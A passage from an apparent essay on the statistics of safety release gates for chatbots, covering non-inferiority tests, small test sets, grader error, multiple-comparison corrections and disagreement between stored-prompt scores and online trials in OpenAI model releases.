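A no-detected-harm rule blocks this candidate only if the measured loss is more than 5 + 1.645 × 10, or about 21.5 points. The true loss is 20 points, so the candidate passes with probability 0.558. Under a non-inferiority test, the candidate passes only if the measured loss is below 5 − 1.645 × 10, or about −11.5 points. A candidate that is truly 20 points worse than the incumbent would have to score about 11.5 points better to pass, which has a probability of 0.00083.

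The example is extreme, but the gap remains when the loss is only slightly too large. In one of the paper's simulations, the candidate's true loss was 2.2 points against a margin of 2, and the test had 512 observations. The no-detected-harm rule released the candidate 92.7% of the time, checking only whether the measured loss was within the margin released it 41% of the time, and the non-inferiority test released it 2.9% of the time. But with few observations, the non-inferiority test also often rejects a candidate that has improved. It passed a candidate with a true gain of one point in only 48% of trials with 128 observations, compared with 96% with 512.

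A significant loss doesn't prove that a candidate is unacceptable, either. One of the compressed models that Kübler and colleagues tested lost 0.79 points, with a standard error of 0.19. That loss is almost certainly real, since chance alone would produce one so large about twice in 100,000 tests. But the data also rule out a loss of more than about 1.1 points, so the model would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. More precise tests detect smaller losses, so a developer that blocked every significant loss would reject more acceptable models as its tests improved.

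### What "comparably" means on 53 prompts

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol performed "comparably" to the June update, with no significant difference, but how informative that finding is depends on the size of the test sets. OpenAI lists the scores without the numbers of prompts, though the scores give a clue. On extremism, the six models compared have only three different scores, 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, which match 50, 49 and 48 passes out of 53. On hate, the scores of 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965 match 57, 56 and 55 passes out of 57.

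This inference from rounded figures could be wrong. Sets of 106 and 114 prompts would fit as well, and so would many much larger ones. However, three of the six models have exactly the same extremism score and two others share another, which would be an odd coincidence on a set of thousands. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, also worked backwards from published accuracies, though with a known number of questions, to rebuild the results of nine models on a knowledge test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant.

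If the extremism set does have 53 prompts, the June update failed three and Sol failed five, a measured loss of 3.8 points. Treating the two results as independent gives a standard error of about 5 points, so the data can't rule out a loss of 12 points. With two independent sets of 53, the true pass rate would have to fall from 94% to about 78%, almost quadrupling the violation rate, before a one-sided test at the 5% level had an 80% chance of detecting the loss. With sets of 106, the pass rate would still have to fall to about 84%.

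OpenAI could have done only slightly better with a paired comparison. The one-sided paired test that Kübler and colleagues recommend counts only the prompts whose results change between versions. If the versions are equally good, each change is equally likely to be a new failure or a repair. Four new failures and no repairs, a loss of 7.5 points on 53 prompts, would then happen by chance with probability 1/2⁴, or 6.25%. That isn't significant at the 5% level, so the versions would still have counted as comparable. For the loss to be significant, Sol would have needed at least five new failures and no repairs, a loss of 9.4 points.

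Small test sets also exaggerate the losses they do detect. Card, Henderson and colleagues explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that when power is low, only unusually large measured differences reach significance. If Sol had really lost 4 points, any significant loss measured on 53 prompts would have been more than twice that size. Card and colleagues also estimated that a popular language test with 1,821 sentences could reliably detect only improvements of about 1 point or more, while the improvements researchers claimed on it averaged 0.57.

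None of this shows that Sol got worse on extremism, but the August scores give little reason to believe that it stayed within a 2-point margin. OpenAI did say what it meant by "comparably". It also reported significant losses of 6.2 points on gore and 5.6 points on sexual content, so its test sets for those categories are presumably larger. Even the drop from 0.933 to 0.925 in October 2025 could come from a single prompt out of 120, although much larger sets could give the same rounded scores.

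### Error bars on small test sets

The calculations so far mostly rely on the normal approximation, which works well when a test has thousands of prompts. Bowyer and colleagues argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred. They simulated 80,000 test results for models whose true accuracy they knew and checked how often the usual 95% interval contained the truth. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. This error is dangerous for a release gate because an interval that is too narrow overstates how certain it is that a candidate is within its margin.

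The approximation fails when a model passes every test. Three of the models in OpenAI's comparison scored 1.000 on hate. If that means 57 out of 57, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend as a replacement, runs from about 94% to 100%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely and updates on the results. For comparing two models on the same questions, they prefer a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Miller's standard errors are fine for the sets of 1,000 or more questions they were meant for, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

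The test that Zhang and colleagues used on handwritten digits avoids the approximation. It is valid for any number of images and any pattern of scores, but this makes its intervals very wide. With only 35 to 37 images per digit, its allowance for chance was about 41 points, while the margin was 3. It therefore rejected the five candidates from the runs in which further training helped, as well as five from an earlier experiment in which the new network's accuracy was deliberately cut from 94.8% to 73.0% by further training on only half of the digits.

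The cautious formula is part of the problem. It requires 6,658 images for an allowance of 3 points, while the normal approximation requires only about 120 if the two networks differ on 4% of them. But that means they differ on only about five images, too few to trust the approximation. A more reliable, exact calculation shows that even if the candidate and the incumbent agreed on every image in a 36-image test, the candidate could still fail up to 8% of all the images that the incumbent gets right, so a 3-point loss couldn't be ruled out. Ruling it out would take about 99 images, again with full agreement. A better statistical test would have helped Zhang and colleagues, but they also needed more data.

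### Harms that rarely show up

The same exact calculation shows how common a harm could still be if it never appears in a test. If a model fails with probability *p* on each prompt, it passes all *n* prompts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For a model that passes all 1,000 prompts in a test, the limit is about 0.3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates a limit of 0.57% for a model with no failures on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 prompts without a single failure.

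A developer that reports a rate of 0% should therefore also report the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't establish that there were no failures, since 4 out of 1,000 also rounds to 0%. The definition of a trial matters too, because 300 attempts at one task without a failure is very little evidence about other tasks. The paper found that one result from OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task, while one from Anthropic counted different tasks with 30 attempts at each.

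Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard when they looked for new kinds of misbehavior in simulated ChatGPT conversations. They required at least ten examples of a new kind before saying that the search should have found it, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds. With about 700,000 samples, they could rule out only kinds that occur more than about 3 times in 100,000. A kind that common would appear about 20 times on average and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Across ten kinds, those chances add up to the total risk of 5%. The conclusion also depends on the search recognizing every kind with at least ten examples, which is a strong assumption.

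Comparing two versions on a rare harm is harder than putting a limit on one version's harm rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines whether eight safety test sets could detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for a set of 250 prompts to 59.3% for a set of 2,100, and reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model. A doubling from 0.5% to 1% is just as hard to detect.

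This is a problem for margins that limit the ratio of violation rates, which seemed the better choice for rare and serious harms. Suppose the candidate's rate may be at most 1.25 times the incumbent's. If both versions fail 1% of the time, showing that the candidate meets this limit takes about 20,000 prompts per version without pairing. If both fail 0.1% of the time, it takes about 200,000. A developer can reduce the number by choosing prompts that make the model fail more often. Detecting a drop from 8% to 4%, for example, takes only about 430 prompts per version. This is a good reason to test on difficult prompts, even though their failure rates won't match those in ordinary use.

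Tests can also measure how close a model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100 will usually pass a test that asks once, but thousands of users asking the same thing would get the dangerous answer many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* of a harmful answer for each prompt, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They convert each *p* to −log(−log *p*) and plot this value for the ten riskiest prompts against the logarithm of the share of prompts that are at least as risky. The points lie roughly on a straight line, and extending it predicts how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

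Most of their misuse tests used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Only ten prompts determine the line, so a different small set can give a quite different forecast. The method also assumes that later requests resemble those in the test, but people who want dangerous answers will change their wording when a request fails.

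A factor of ten is far too coarse to show that a candidate's violation rate is within 1.25 times the incumbent's. Still, the underlying measurements could help a developer whose two versions both pass every prompt. If the probability of a harmful answer on the riskiest prompts has risen from 0.1% to 5%, the candidate has become worse, but the pass rate probably wouldn't show it. The developer would need many answers per prompt to measure this change. Jones and colleagues took 100 to 500 when they estimated the probabilities by sampling.

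### When the grader makes mistakes

Adding more prompts doesn't correct a grader's consistent errors. A grader's accuracy depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable answers it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the raw score from an imperfect grader is generally biased, and that people usually report it without an interval.

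Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and the true violation rate is 5% for the incumbent and 7% for the candidate. The grader flags 80% of the violations and 3% of the acceptable answers, so it flags 6.85% of the incumbent's answers and 8.39% of the candidate's. The measured loss is therefore 1.54 points, although the true loss is 2 points. The grader shrinks every difference by the same factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.77 here. A 2-point margin on the measured scores therefore allows a true loss of 2.6 points, and a company that wants to limit the true loss to 2 points should set its margin at about 1.5.

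If the developer knows the two error rates, it can recover the true violation rate from the measured one:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the incumbent, this gives (0.0685 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.77, or 5%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, applies this correction because its grader flags too much. But it presents the corrected figures only as a secondary check alongside the uncorrected ones. This is sensible because the correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the grader's errors.

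Those errors can also differ between the two versions. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a grader's error rates may depend on what it reads, so a developer can't generally measure them on one system and apply them to another. Suppose the candidate writes in a more careful tone, and the grader wrongly flags only 1% of its acceptable answers instead of 3%. The candidate's measured violation rate is then 6.53%, lower than the incumbent's 6.85%, even though it actually breaks the policy more often. With a huge number of prompts, a non-inferiority test would almost certainly pass this candidate.

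To guard against this, people have to check a random sample of the grader's verdicts on each version separately. Even then, the estimate is rough when violations are uncommon. At a 5% violation rate, 1,000 answers contain only about 50 violations. If the grader catches 80% of violations, an estimate of that share would have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, even if people checked all 1,000 answers.

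## How to decide on many categories at once

A test that works well for one category is much more likely to flag or fail an equally safe candidate when a developer applies it to twenty. Suppose the candidate is exactly as safe as the incumbent in every category, and chance affects each category independently. If the developer tests for significant harm and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each category, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it instead runs twenty non-inferiority tests with 80% power each, the probability that the candidate passes all of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. With OpenAI's 13 categories, these probabilities would be 49% and 5.5%.

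The usual remedy for running many tests is to make each one stricter, which statisticians call a multiple-comparison correction. This reduces false alarms but makes the second problem worse.

### Why the correction depends on the decision

If a rule blocks the candidate when any category shows significant harm, each added category raises the chance of a false alarm, which would block a harmless update. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With twenty categories, testing each at the 0.25% level keeps the total risk to at most 5%.

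A rule that releases the candidate only if it passes a non-inferiority test in every category needs no correction for multiple testing. Suppose the candidate is worse on extremism by more than the margin. It then passes the extremism test at most 5% of the time. Since it must pass all twenty tests to be released, the developer releases it at most 5% of the time, and the other nineteen tests can only lower that chance. The same argument holds whichever category is the bad one and however many categories there are, and it doesn't require the categories to be independent.

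Statisticians call a rule that requires a pass in every category an intersection-union test. The hypothesis to be rejected is a union, because it holds if the candidate exceeds its margin in any category. When one significant result is enough, the method is a union-intersection test, and each individual test has to be stricter. The names are easy to mix up, and *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) corrects blog readers who had credited Berger with the wrong one. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) applies intersection-union tests to trials that check whether two drug products are equivalent.

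Drug regulators follow the same logic. According to the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a useless drug given ten independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, will appear to work about 22% of the time, so the company has to correct for the number of tests. But if a migraine drug must relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, the company tests each without correction. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators, also requires non-inferiority on two benchmarks and makes no correction.

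Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, object that requiring a drug to pass a separate test on every outcome can be much stricter than it looks. If a drug has no effect on either of two independent outcomes and each is tested at 2.5%, it passes both tests only about 0.06% of the time (0.025 × 0.025). Testing each outcome at about 15.8% would raise that chance to 2.5% and let far more good drugs through. They add that the right adjustment depends on how closely the outcomes are related.

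Relaxing the tests in this way would be a serious mistake for a release gate. The calculation assumes that the drug fails on every outcome, whereas a model update typically gets worse at one thing while improving at others. A candidate that exceeds its margin on extremism and is much better at everything else could pass the extremism test 15.8% of the time, and no other test would stop it. With twenty categories and a total risk of 5%, the same reasoning would allow an 86% risk of error in each test. The FDA also refuses to relax the individual tests, because each outcome matters in its own right.

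### Thirty-two categories in a simulation

Zhang and colleagues extended their simulation, in which a category loses 2.2 points against a 2-point margin, to 8 and 32 categories with 512 examples each. Only one category exceeded its margin, and all the others improved by 8 points. The table gives the share of 20,000 trials in which each rule released this candidate.

| Rule for release | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
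|---|---|---|---|
| No category shows significant harm, with Bonferroni correction | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Every measured loss is within its margin | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Every category passes an exact non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| The same, with an unnecessary Bonferroni correction | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

The true loss was only 0.002 beyond the margin on a scale from 0 to 1, so releasing this candidate would not have been a serious mistake. But the no-detected-harm rule would also miss larger losses. With 32 categories, each harm test runs at the 0.16% level, and the rule blocks the candidate only if some measured loss exceeds about 4.6 points. A candidate with a true loss of 4.6 points in one category, more than twice the margin, would therefore get through about half the time.

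The correction causes this because it requires stronger evidence of harm in each category as the developer tests more categories. A developer could therefore weaken a rule that requires no detected harm by adding categories in which nothing ever goes wrong.

The non-inferiority rule has the opposite weakness, because it rejects good candidates more often as the number of categories grows. It released a candidate that had improved by one point in every category 96% of the time with one category, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. Adding the unnecessary correction cut the last two rates to 16% and almost zero. Increasing the data to 2,048 examples per category let the uncorrected rule release the candidate practically every time, even with 32 categories.

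The 24% figure also assumes that chance affects each category independently. When Zhang and colleagues used the same random draws for all 32 categories, the rule released the good candidate in 96% of trials and still released the bad one in fewer than 3%. Real categories are probably somewhere between fully independent and fully linked. If a developer grades the same conversations against several policies, the results will tend to rise and fall together, but prompts written to provoke help with extremism will provide little information about emotional reliance.

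### What it costs to pass every test

A developer that wants an unchanged model to pass all its tests 80% of the time needs much more than 80% power in each. With twenty independent categories, each test needs a power of 0.8^(1/20), or 98.9%. In the earlier example with a 2-point margin and a 95% pass rate, the number of prompts per category and version rises from about 1,470 to about 3,700:

| Categories | Chance of passing all, at 80% power each | Separate prompts for 80% overall, per category and version | Same prompts for both versions, 4% differ |
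|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1,470 | 620 |
| 5 | 33% | 2,670 | 1,130 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 3,670 | 1,550 |
| 100 | Practically zero | 4,790 | 2,020 |

The number of prompts needed per category grows slowly with the number of categories, rising only about 30% from 20 categories to 100. The total can still be large because the developer needs that many prompts in every category. The 32,000 prompts calculated earlier for a 1-point margin in 13 categories give each test 80% power, so an unchanged model would usually fail at least one test. Raising its chance of passing all 13 to 80% takes about 74,000 prompts.

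As with a single category, a better candidate needs far fewer prompts. If it has truly gained one point in each of the twenty categories, a paired comparison needs about 690 prompts per category instead of 1,550. Since one failure blocks the release, the developer can also test the category most likely to fail first and stop if it does, which leaves the prompts for the remaining categories unused for the next candidate.

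Merging related categories would reduce the number of prompts needed. Heart trials do something similar when they count heart attacks, strokes and deaths as a single outcome. The FDA accepts this but warns that the combined result can look good even when the most important part has become worse. If OpenAI merged its categories for threatening and non-violent hate, fewer insults could offset more threats in the combined result, which separate margins are meant to prevent.

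### Testing many candidates

The proof covers only one candidate. A developer that tests several and releases whichever one passes needs a correction even under the non-inferiority rule, because a bad candidate may pass by luck.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that had each lost 2.05 points against a 2-point margin, with 2,048 observations per candidate. Each had about a 4% chance of passing, but when the developer could release any candidate that passed, it released a bad one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% risk by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates' results were independent, whereas chance affects the results of real variants of one model in much the same way, so the problem would usually be smaller in practice.

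Dividing the risk among candidates means each test needs more prompts. With five candidates, each gets a 1% risk, and the paired test with a 2-point margin needs about 1,000 prompts for one category instead of 620. The number of categories doesn't affect this correction, because each candidate still has to pass every category's test.

Two other methods avoid the stricter level. The developer can choose one candidate on development data and test only that one, as in the procedure described earlier. Or it can write down an order in advance, test the candidates in that order at the full 5% level until one fails, and then release any that passed. A bad model can get through only if the first bad candidate in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

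Testing in a fixed order suits a team that has blended the old and new versions in several proportions and wants the strongest blend it can show to be safe. The order matters because if the first blend fails by bad luck, the team has to stop testing, even if the second would have passed easily.

### Spotify's rule

Spotify has to make similar decisions about each change to its app, which it A/B tests on many metrics. Schultzberg and colleagues, who work on Spotify's experimentation platform, describe a written rule that combines four types of metric. The third column of the table below shows how a chatbot developer might use each type.

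| Type | Spotify's example | Possible use for a chatbot | Condition for release | Risk of error per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | Better answers on mental health | At least one improves significantly | 5% divided by the number of success metrics |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Each harm category | All pass a non-inferiority test | The full 5% |
| Deterioration | Share of users whose app crashes | Accuracy on factual questions | None gets significantly worse | A separate 5%, divided by the number of metrics of all types |
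| Quality | Whether the groups of users have the planned sizes | Whether both versions answered the same prompts | No test finds a fault | The same as for deterioration |

Success metrics need a stricter level because any one of them is enough. Guardrails don't, for the reason given above, but each extra guardrail is another way for a good change to fail. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore correct the power instead. Suppose Spotify accepts a 20% risk of rejecting a good change, has five guardrails, and allows a total risk of 5% for false alarms from the deterioration and quality tests. The risk of a miss in each success or guardrail test then has to be

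(0.20 − 0.05) / (0.95 × 6) ≈ 2.6%,

which means a power of about 97.4%. The 6 stands for the five guardrails plus the requirement that at least one success metric improves.

Simulations tested this rule with five success metrics, five guardrails, two further deterioration metrics and two quality tests. When the metrics were independent, the rule approved good changes only 25.5% of the time without any correction. The common practice of dividing the risk of false positives among all the tests raised this only to 32.3%. The proposed correction raised it to 85.9%, above the 80% target. When the metrics were strongly correlated, the correction required more data than necessary, and the rule approved about 95% of good changes.

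Spotify also tests its success and guardrail metrics for deterioration. It can therefore block a change that has passed a guardrail's non-inferiority test, if the loss is within the margin but statistically significant. Schultzberg and colleagues see this as protection against margins that are too wide. For a chatbot, it seems better to send such cases to reviewers, because a statistically significant loss can still be small enough to accept.

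The paper reports that teams hesitate to make a metric a guardrail if testing it would take too many users, but they still look at it when they decide. The metric then affects the decision without any control over the risk of error. A chatbot developer could easily do the same with extremism, because specialists have to write the test prompts. The developer should fix the list of guardrails before testing, as it does the margins, because dropping a category always makes the non-inferiority rule easier to pass.

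### Methods for finding out what got worse

A developer that uses non-inferiority tests for release will still want to know which categories have deteriorated, so that it can repair them. Corrections for multiple tests are useful in this search for harm. Suppose the developer tests four categories and gets the *p*-values below. A *p*-value is the probability of measuring a loss at least this large by chance if the true pass rate hasn't changed. Each correction method flags a category when its *p*-value is small enough.

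| Category | *p*-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.004 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Gore | 0.015 | – | Flag | Flag |
| Harassment | 0.030 | – | – | Flag |
| Extremism | 0.200 | – | – | – |

With the Bonferroni method, the developer compares every *p*-value with 0.05/4, or 0.0125. Schultzberg and colleagues prefer it to more powerful methods because it is easy to explain and gives each category a simple confidence interval. The FDA describes a version that divides the 5% unequally, using weights set in advance, for example 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A developer could give the most severe tier of harms the largest share, so that weaker evidence is enough to raise an alarm there.

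Holm's method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/4. If that is significant, it compares the next smallest with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't significant. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the risk of any false alarm at 5%. It flags at least as many categories as Bonferroni, so it can show the team more to repair. But it is no better for deciding whether to block a release, because its first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so if Bonferroni flags nothing, neither does Holm.

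*SafeStart* (2026) uses both kinds of test on language models that run only some of their internal "expert" networks to save computing power. It tests for harm, with Holm's correction across three models, to find out whether cutting the number of experts makes models less safe. It uses a non-inferiority test on each model, with a margin of 3 points set in advance, to show that its remedy works.

A correction has to cover all the tests the developer ran, including unreported ones. When Chandrahas compared neighbors in a ranking of nine models, the correction covered all 36 possible pairs, not just the eight neighboring ones. A developer that searches 40 categories for harm and publishes the 13 most interesting results still has to correct for 40 tests.

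Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false, rather than the chance of any false flag. It compares the *k*-th smallest of *m* *p*-values with a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*, finds the largest *k* for which the *p*-value is within its limit, and flags the categories with the *k* smallest *p*-values. Harassment has the third smallest of four *p*-values, so its limit is 0.0375. The method suits a search through hundreds of narrow subcategories, where a few false flags do little harm and Bonferroni would miss most real losses.

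Drug researchers have the same problem with side effects, which can number in the hundreds and fall into related groups. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* reviews methods for handling this problem, including one by Mehrotra and Heyse that controls the false discovery rate both for groups of side effects and for individual ones. A developer could apply that method to broad harm categories and their subcategories.

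Sometimes it may be best not to correct for multiple tests. *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* reports that the European regulator, in its guidance, treats tests of side effects as a way to flag possible problems and considers correcting them counterproductive. An international guideline, however, describes correction as useful even there. For a chatbot, the answer probably depends on what a flag leads to. Twenty uncorrected tests at the 5% level raise one false flag per harmless update on average. That is far too many if every flag blocks a release, but acceptable if a flag only means that a specialist spends an afternoon reading failed answers, since uncorrected tests miss fewer real losses.

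### Borrowing data from other categories

Partial pooling takes a different approach and changes the estimates themselves. If a developer has few prompts on one kind of self-harm, results on other kinds may help it guess how much the model has changed. In the version that Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, build on, the estimate for a category is

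*γ* × (its own result) + (1 − *γ*) × (the value predicted from all categories),

where *γ* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *d*). Here *d* is the variance of the category's own result, and *σ*² measures how much the true values differ from the prediction. A category with plenty of data keeps nearly its own result, while one with little data moves most of the way to the prediction.

Kawano and colleagues tested this on a language model's accuracy in 34 types of task, with only about 27 graded questions for each. Pulling the results toward a common average barely helped. When they also used the difficulty of each question for earlier models and the grouping of the tasks, the typical error fell from 8.2 points to 5.9. On a second dataset, of users' satisfaction with chatbot answers, the best statistical model narrowed the confidence intervals for the least precise categories from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point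 scale.

But a regression budget is meant to catch the category that differs from the rest. Suppose an update improves the average category by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points between categories, but truly loses 4 points on extremism. The developer measures that change with a standard error of 2 points. Then *γ* is 4/(4 + 4), or one half, and a measured loss of 4 points becomes an estimated loss of 1 point. The candidate seems to be within a 2-point margin on extremism because it improved in other categories.

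*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) points out that pooling can reduce the average error while increasing the error for a group far from the center. In this example, the expected squared error for extremism rises from 4 to 10. Good average accuracy does not rule out this problem. In the first study by Kawano and colleagues, the intervals contained the true value about 93% to 95% of the time, averaged over all task types, but the misses could be concentrated in the unusual ones.

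Some statisticians argue that pooling makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary, since it pulls extreme results back toward the rest. *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (2019) disputes this and finds that hierarchical Bayesian models can still have the problem. Even if pooling reduces false alarms, it can also hide a real loss in one category by averaging it with the others.

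Pooling is more useful before the release test. A team with a few dozen prompts in each of a hundred subcategories can pool the results to guess where the candidate is weakest, then repair those areas and write more prompts for them. The release test should rely on each category's own results.

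## When test scores and live use disagree

A regression budget limits how much worse an updated model may score on stored test prompts. This helps only if lower scores tend to mean more harm to users, and a developer can't confirm that by testing alone, even with thousands of new prompts in every category. Developers can check it with online measurements, in which they grade real users' conversations during a limited trial or after launch. OpenAI reported both test scores and online measurements for two releases, and the results partly disagreed each time.

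### GPT-5.1, November 2025

GPT-5.1 came in two versions: Instant, for everyday chat, and Thinking, which reasons longer before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares Instant with the October 3 update and Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking. It reports early results from A/B tests as well as results on the usual stored prompts.

| Model and category | Pass rate on stored prompts | Online result |
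|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 0.944 → 0.883 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | 0.986 → 0.945 | Worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | 0.466 → 0.684 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 0.812 → 0.785 | Better, high confidence |

Instant's violation rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on the mental health prompts and from 1.4% to 5.5% on the emotional reliance prompts. OpenAI called both increases slight, released the model and said it would keep investigating. It warned that the online results had "wide error bars", because bad answers in these situations are very rare and A/B tests are fairly small.

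For Instant, the stored prompts and live data disagreed only on mental health, where the live evidence was weak. Both suggested that Instant did worse on emotional reliance. The results for Thinking are a better reason to trust live data. A 2-point margin on the stored prompts would have blocked Thinking over emotional reliance, even though the model probably made that problem less common among real users.

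OpenAI's description of the stored prompts suggests how test scores and live use can disagree. The prompts are typically very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, so the candidate has to recover from another model's mistakes. In real use, the earlier replies would be the candidate's own. A model that seldom lets a conversation go wrong could therefore do better in real use than one that recovers well, but still score lower on this test.

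### GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026

The second case involves a larger loss in a more dangerous category. In one of OpenAI's tests, an AI model plays a difficult user in distress and reacts to each answer, so the conversation develops differently with each version of the assistant. The pass rate is the share of all the assistant's messages in the conversation that break no policy.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass rate of 0.901 on self-harm, against 0.967 for the June update it was to replace, so the violation rate had tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant. It released Sol anyway because, it said, it had seen no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance "during online experimentation". It promised to continue monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. It did not report the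 number of conversations, rates or error bars for the online experiments.

Other results make the loss look narrower. On the ordinary stored prompts about self-harm, Sol scored 0.934 and the June update 0.937. On a separate set for teenagers, Sol scored slightly higher than the June update. Any weakness in Sol seems to have appeared mainly in long conversations with a persistent user. Even in those conversations, Sol did better than every version before June, none of which scored above 0.852.

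Sol scored lower than the June update on gore (0.765, down from 0.827) and sexual content (0.914, down from 0.970). For these losses, OpenAI relied on safeguards outside the model instead of live data, so the safeguards have to block enough violations to offset the losses. On the sexual prompts, Sol's violation rate was 8.6%, compared with 3.0% for the June update. If the safeguard against graphic erotic content was new, it would have to stop about 65% of Sol's violations to bring the rate back to 3.0%. If the June update already had the same safeguard, it would probably reduce both rates and leave Sol worse. For gore, OpenAI cited no protection for adults. Testing both versions with their safeguards on would have shown how much of each loss reached users.

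### How much a quiet trial proves

One reading of the August decision is that OpenAI was right to trust the live data, because the purpose of a budget is to limit harm to users, and artificial conversations designed to be difficult are only a substitute for watching what happens to them. The other is that a small trial had almost no chance of finding a rare harm, so finding none couldn't outweigh a significant loss on the tests.

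The second reading depends on the size of the trial. Suppose the incumbent gives a harmful answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the candidate in 2. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, detecting the difference takes

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 185,000 conversations per version.

Detecting a tripling of the rate would take about 62,000 answers per version, while detecting a 50% rise would take about 620,000. Real rates can be even lower than the one assumed here. Williams and colleagues found 3.7 self-harm violations per 100,000 answers by GPT-5.4. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 500,000 answers per version.

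With only 20,000 conversations per version, the company in the example should expect two harmful answers from the incumbent and four from the candidate. About 27% of the time, the candidate would by chance give no more harmful answers than the incumbent. The company could then truthfully report that it saw no increase, even though the underlying rate had doubled.

OpenAI can run much larger trials than this. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so a trial on 1% of them would include about 10 million people. Its August experiments may have been large enough to justify the release, but nobody outside the company can tell which reading is right without knowing how large they were.

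Even a large trial can miss a decline in behavior that affects few people. Suppose long conversations with people in crisis produce a tenth of all self-harm violations, and the candidate triples the rate in those conversations without changing it elsewhere. The overall rate rises by only 20%. If it started at 1 in 10,000, detecting the rise would take about 3.4 million conversations per version. The simulated conversations could then correctly show that people at greatest risk are worse off, while the live data correctly show that the average has barely changed. A trial would be better at detecting this decline if it counted long conversations about self-harm separately.

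Transluce, an independent evaluator, describes two further advantages of simulated users in an August 2026 study of 77 model variants. The same 157 simulated users can talk to every model, while in real life "no two users have the same conversation twice". Simulation also doesn't expose anyone in crisis to a bad answer. In the example of the doubled rate, the trial that detects the problem gives real people about 18 more harmful answers than the incumbent would have. Transluce used anonymized data on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude to make its simulated users more realistic, but many of these simulated users still represent deliberately difficult cases.

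### Why stored prompts can mislead

A developer's choice of test prompts can decide which version looks better. Suppose two equally safe models each reliably fail their own random 5% of a large pool of prompts. If the developer tests only the prompts that the old model fails, the old model passes none of them and the new one passes about 95%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a milder form of this effect. In one of its tests, two older models refused fewer of the harmful requests, which the card calls "expected" because attackers had designed the requests to get past earlier models.

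This makes gains on such a test less impressive and losses more worrying, since the candidate did worse despite having an advantage. But training can reverse the bias. The June update scored 11.5 points higher than the May update on the simulated self-harm conversations, and OpenAI doesn't say how it achieved this. If it trained the June update on similar conversations, the test favored the incumbent and made Sol's loss look larger than it was. A developer can avoid both problems by drawing prompts from ordinary traffic, or from the failures of a third model, and keeping them out of training.

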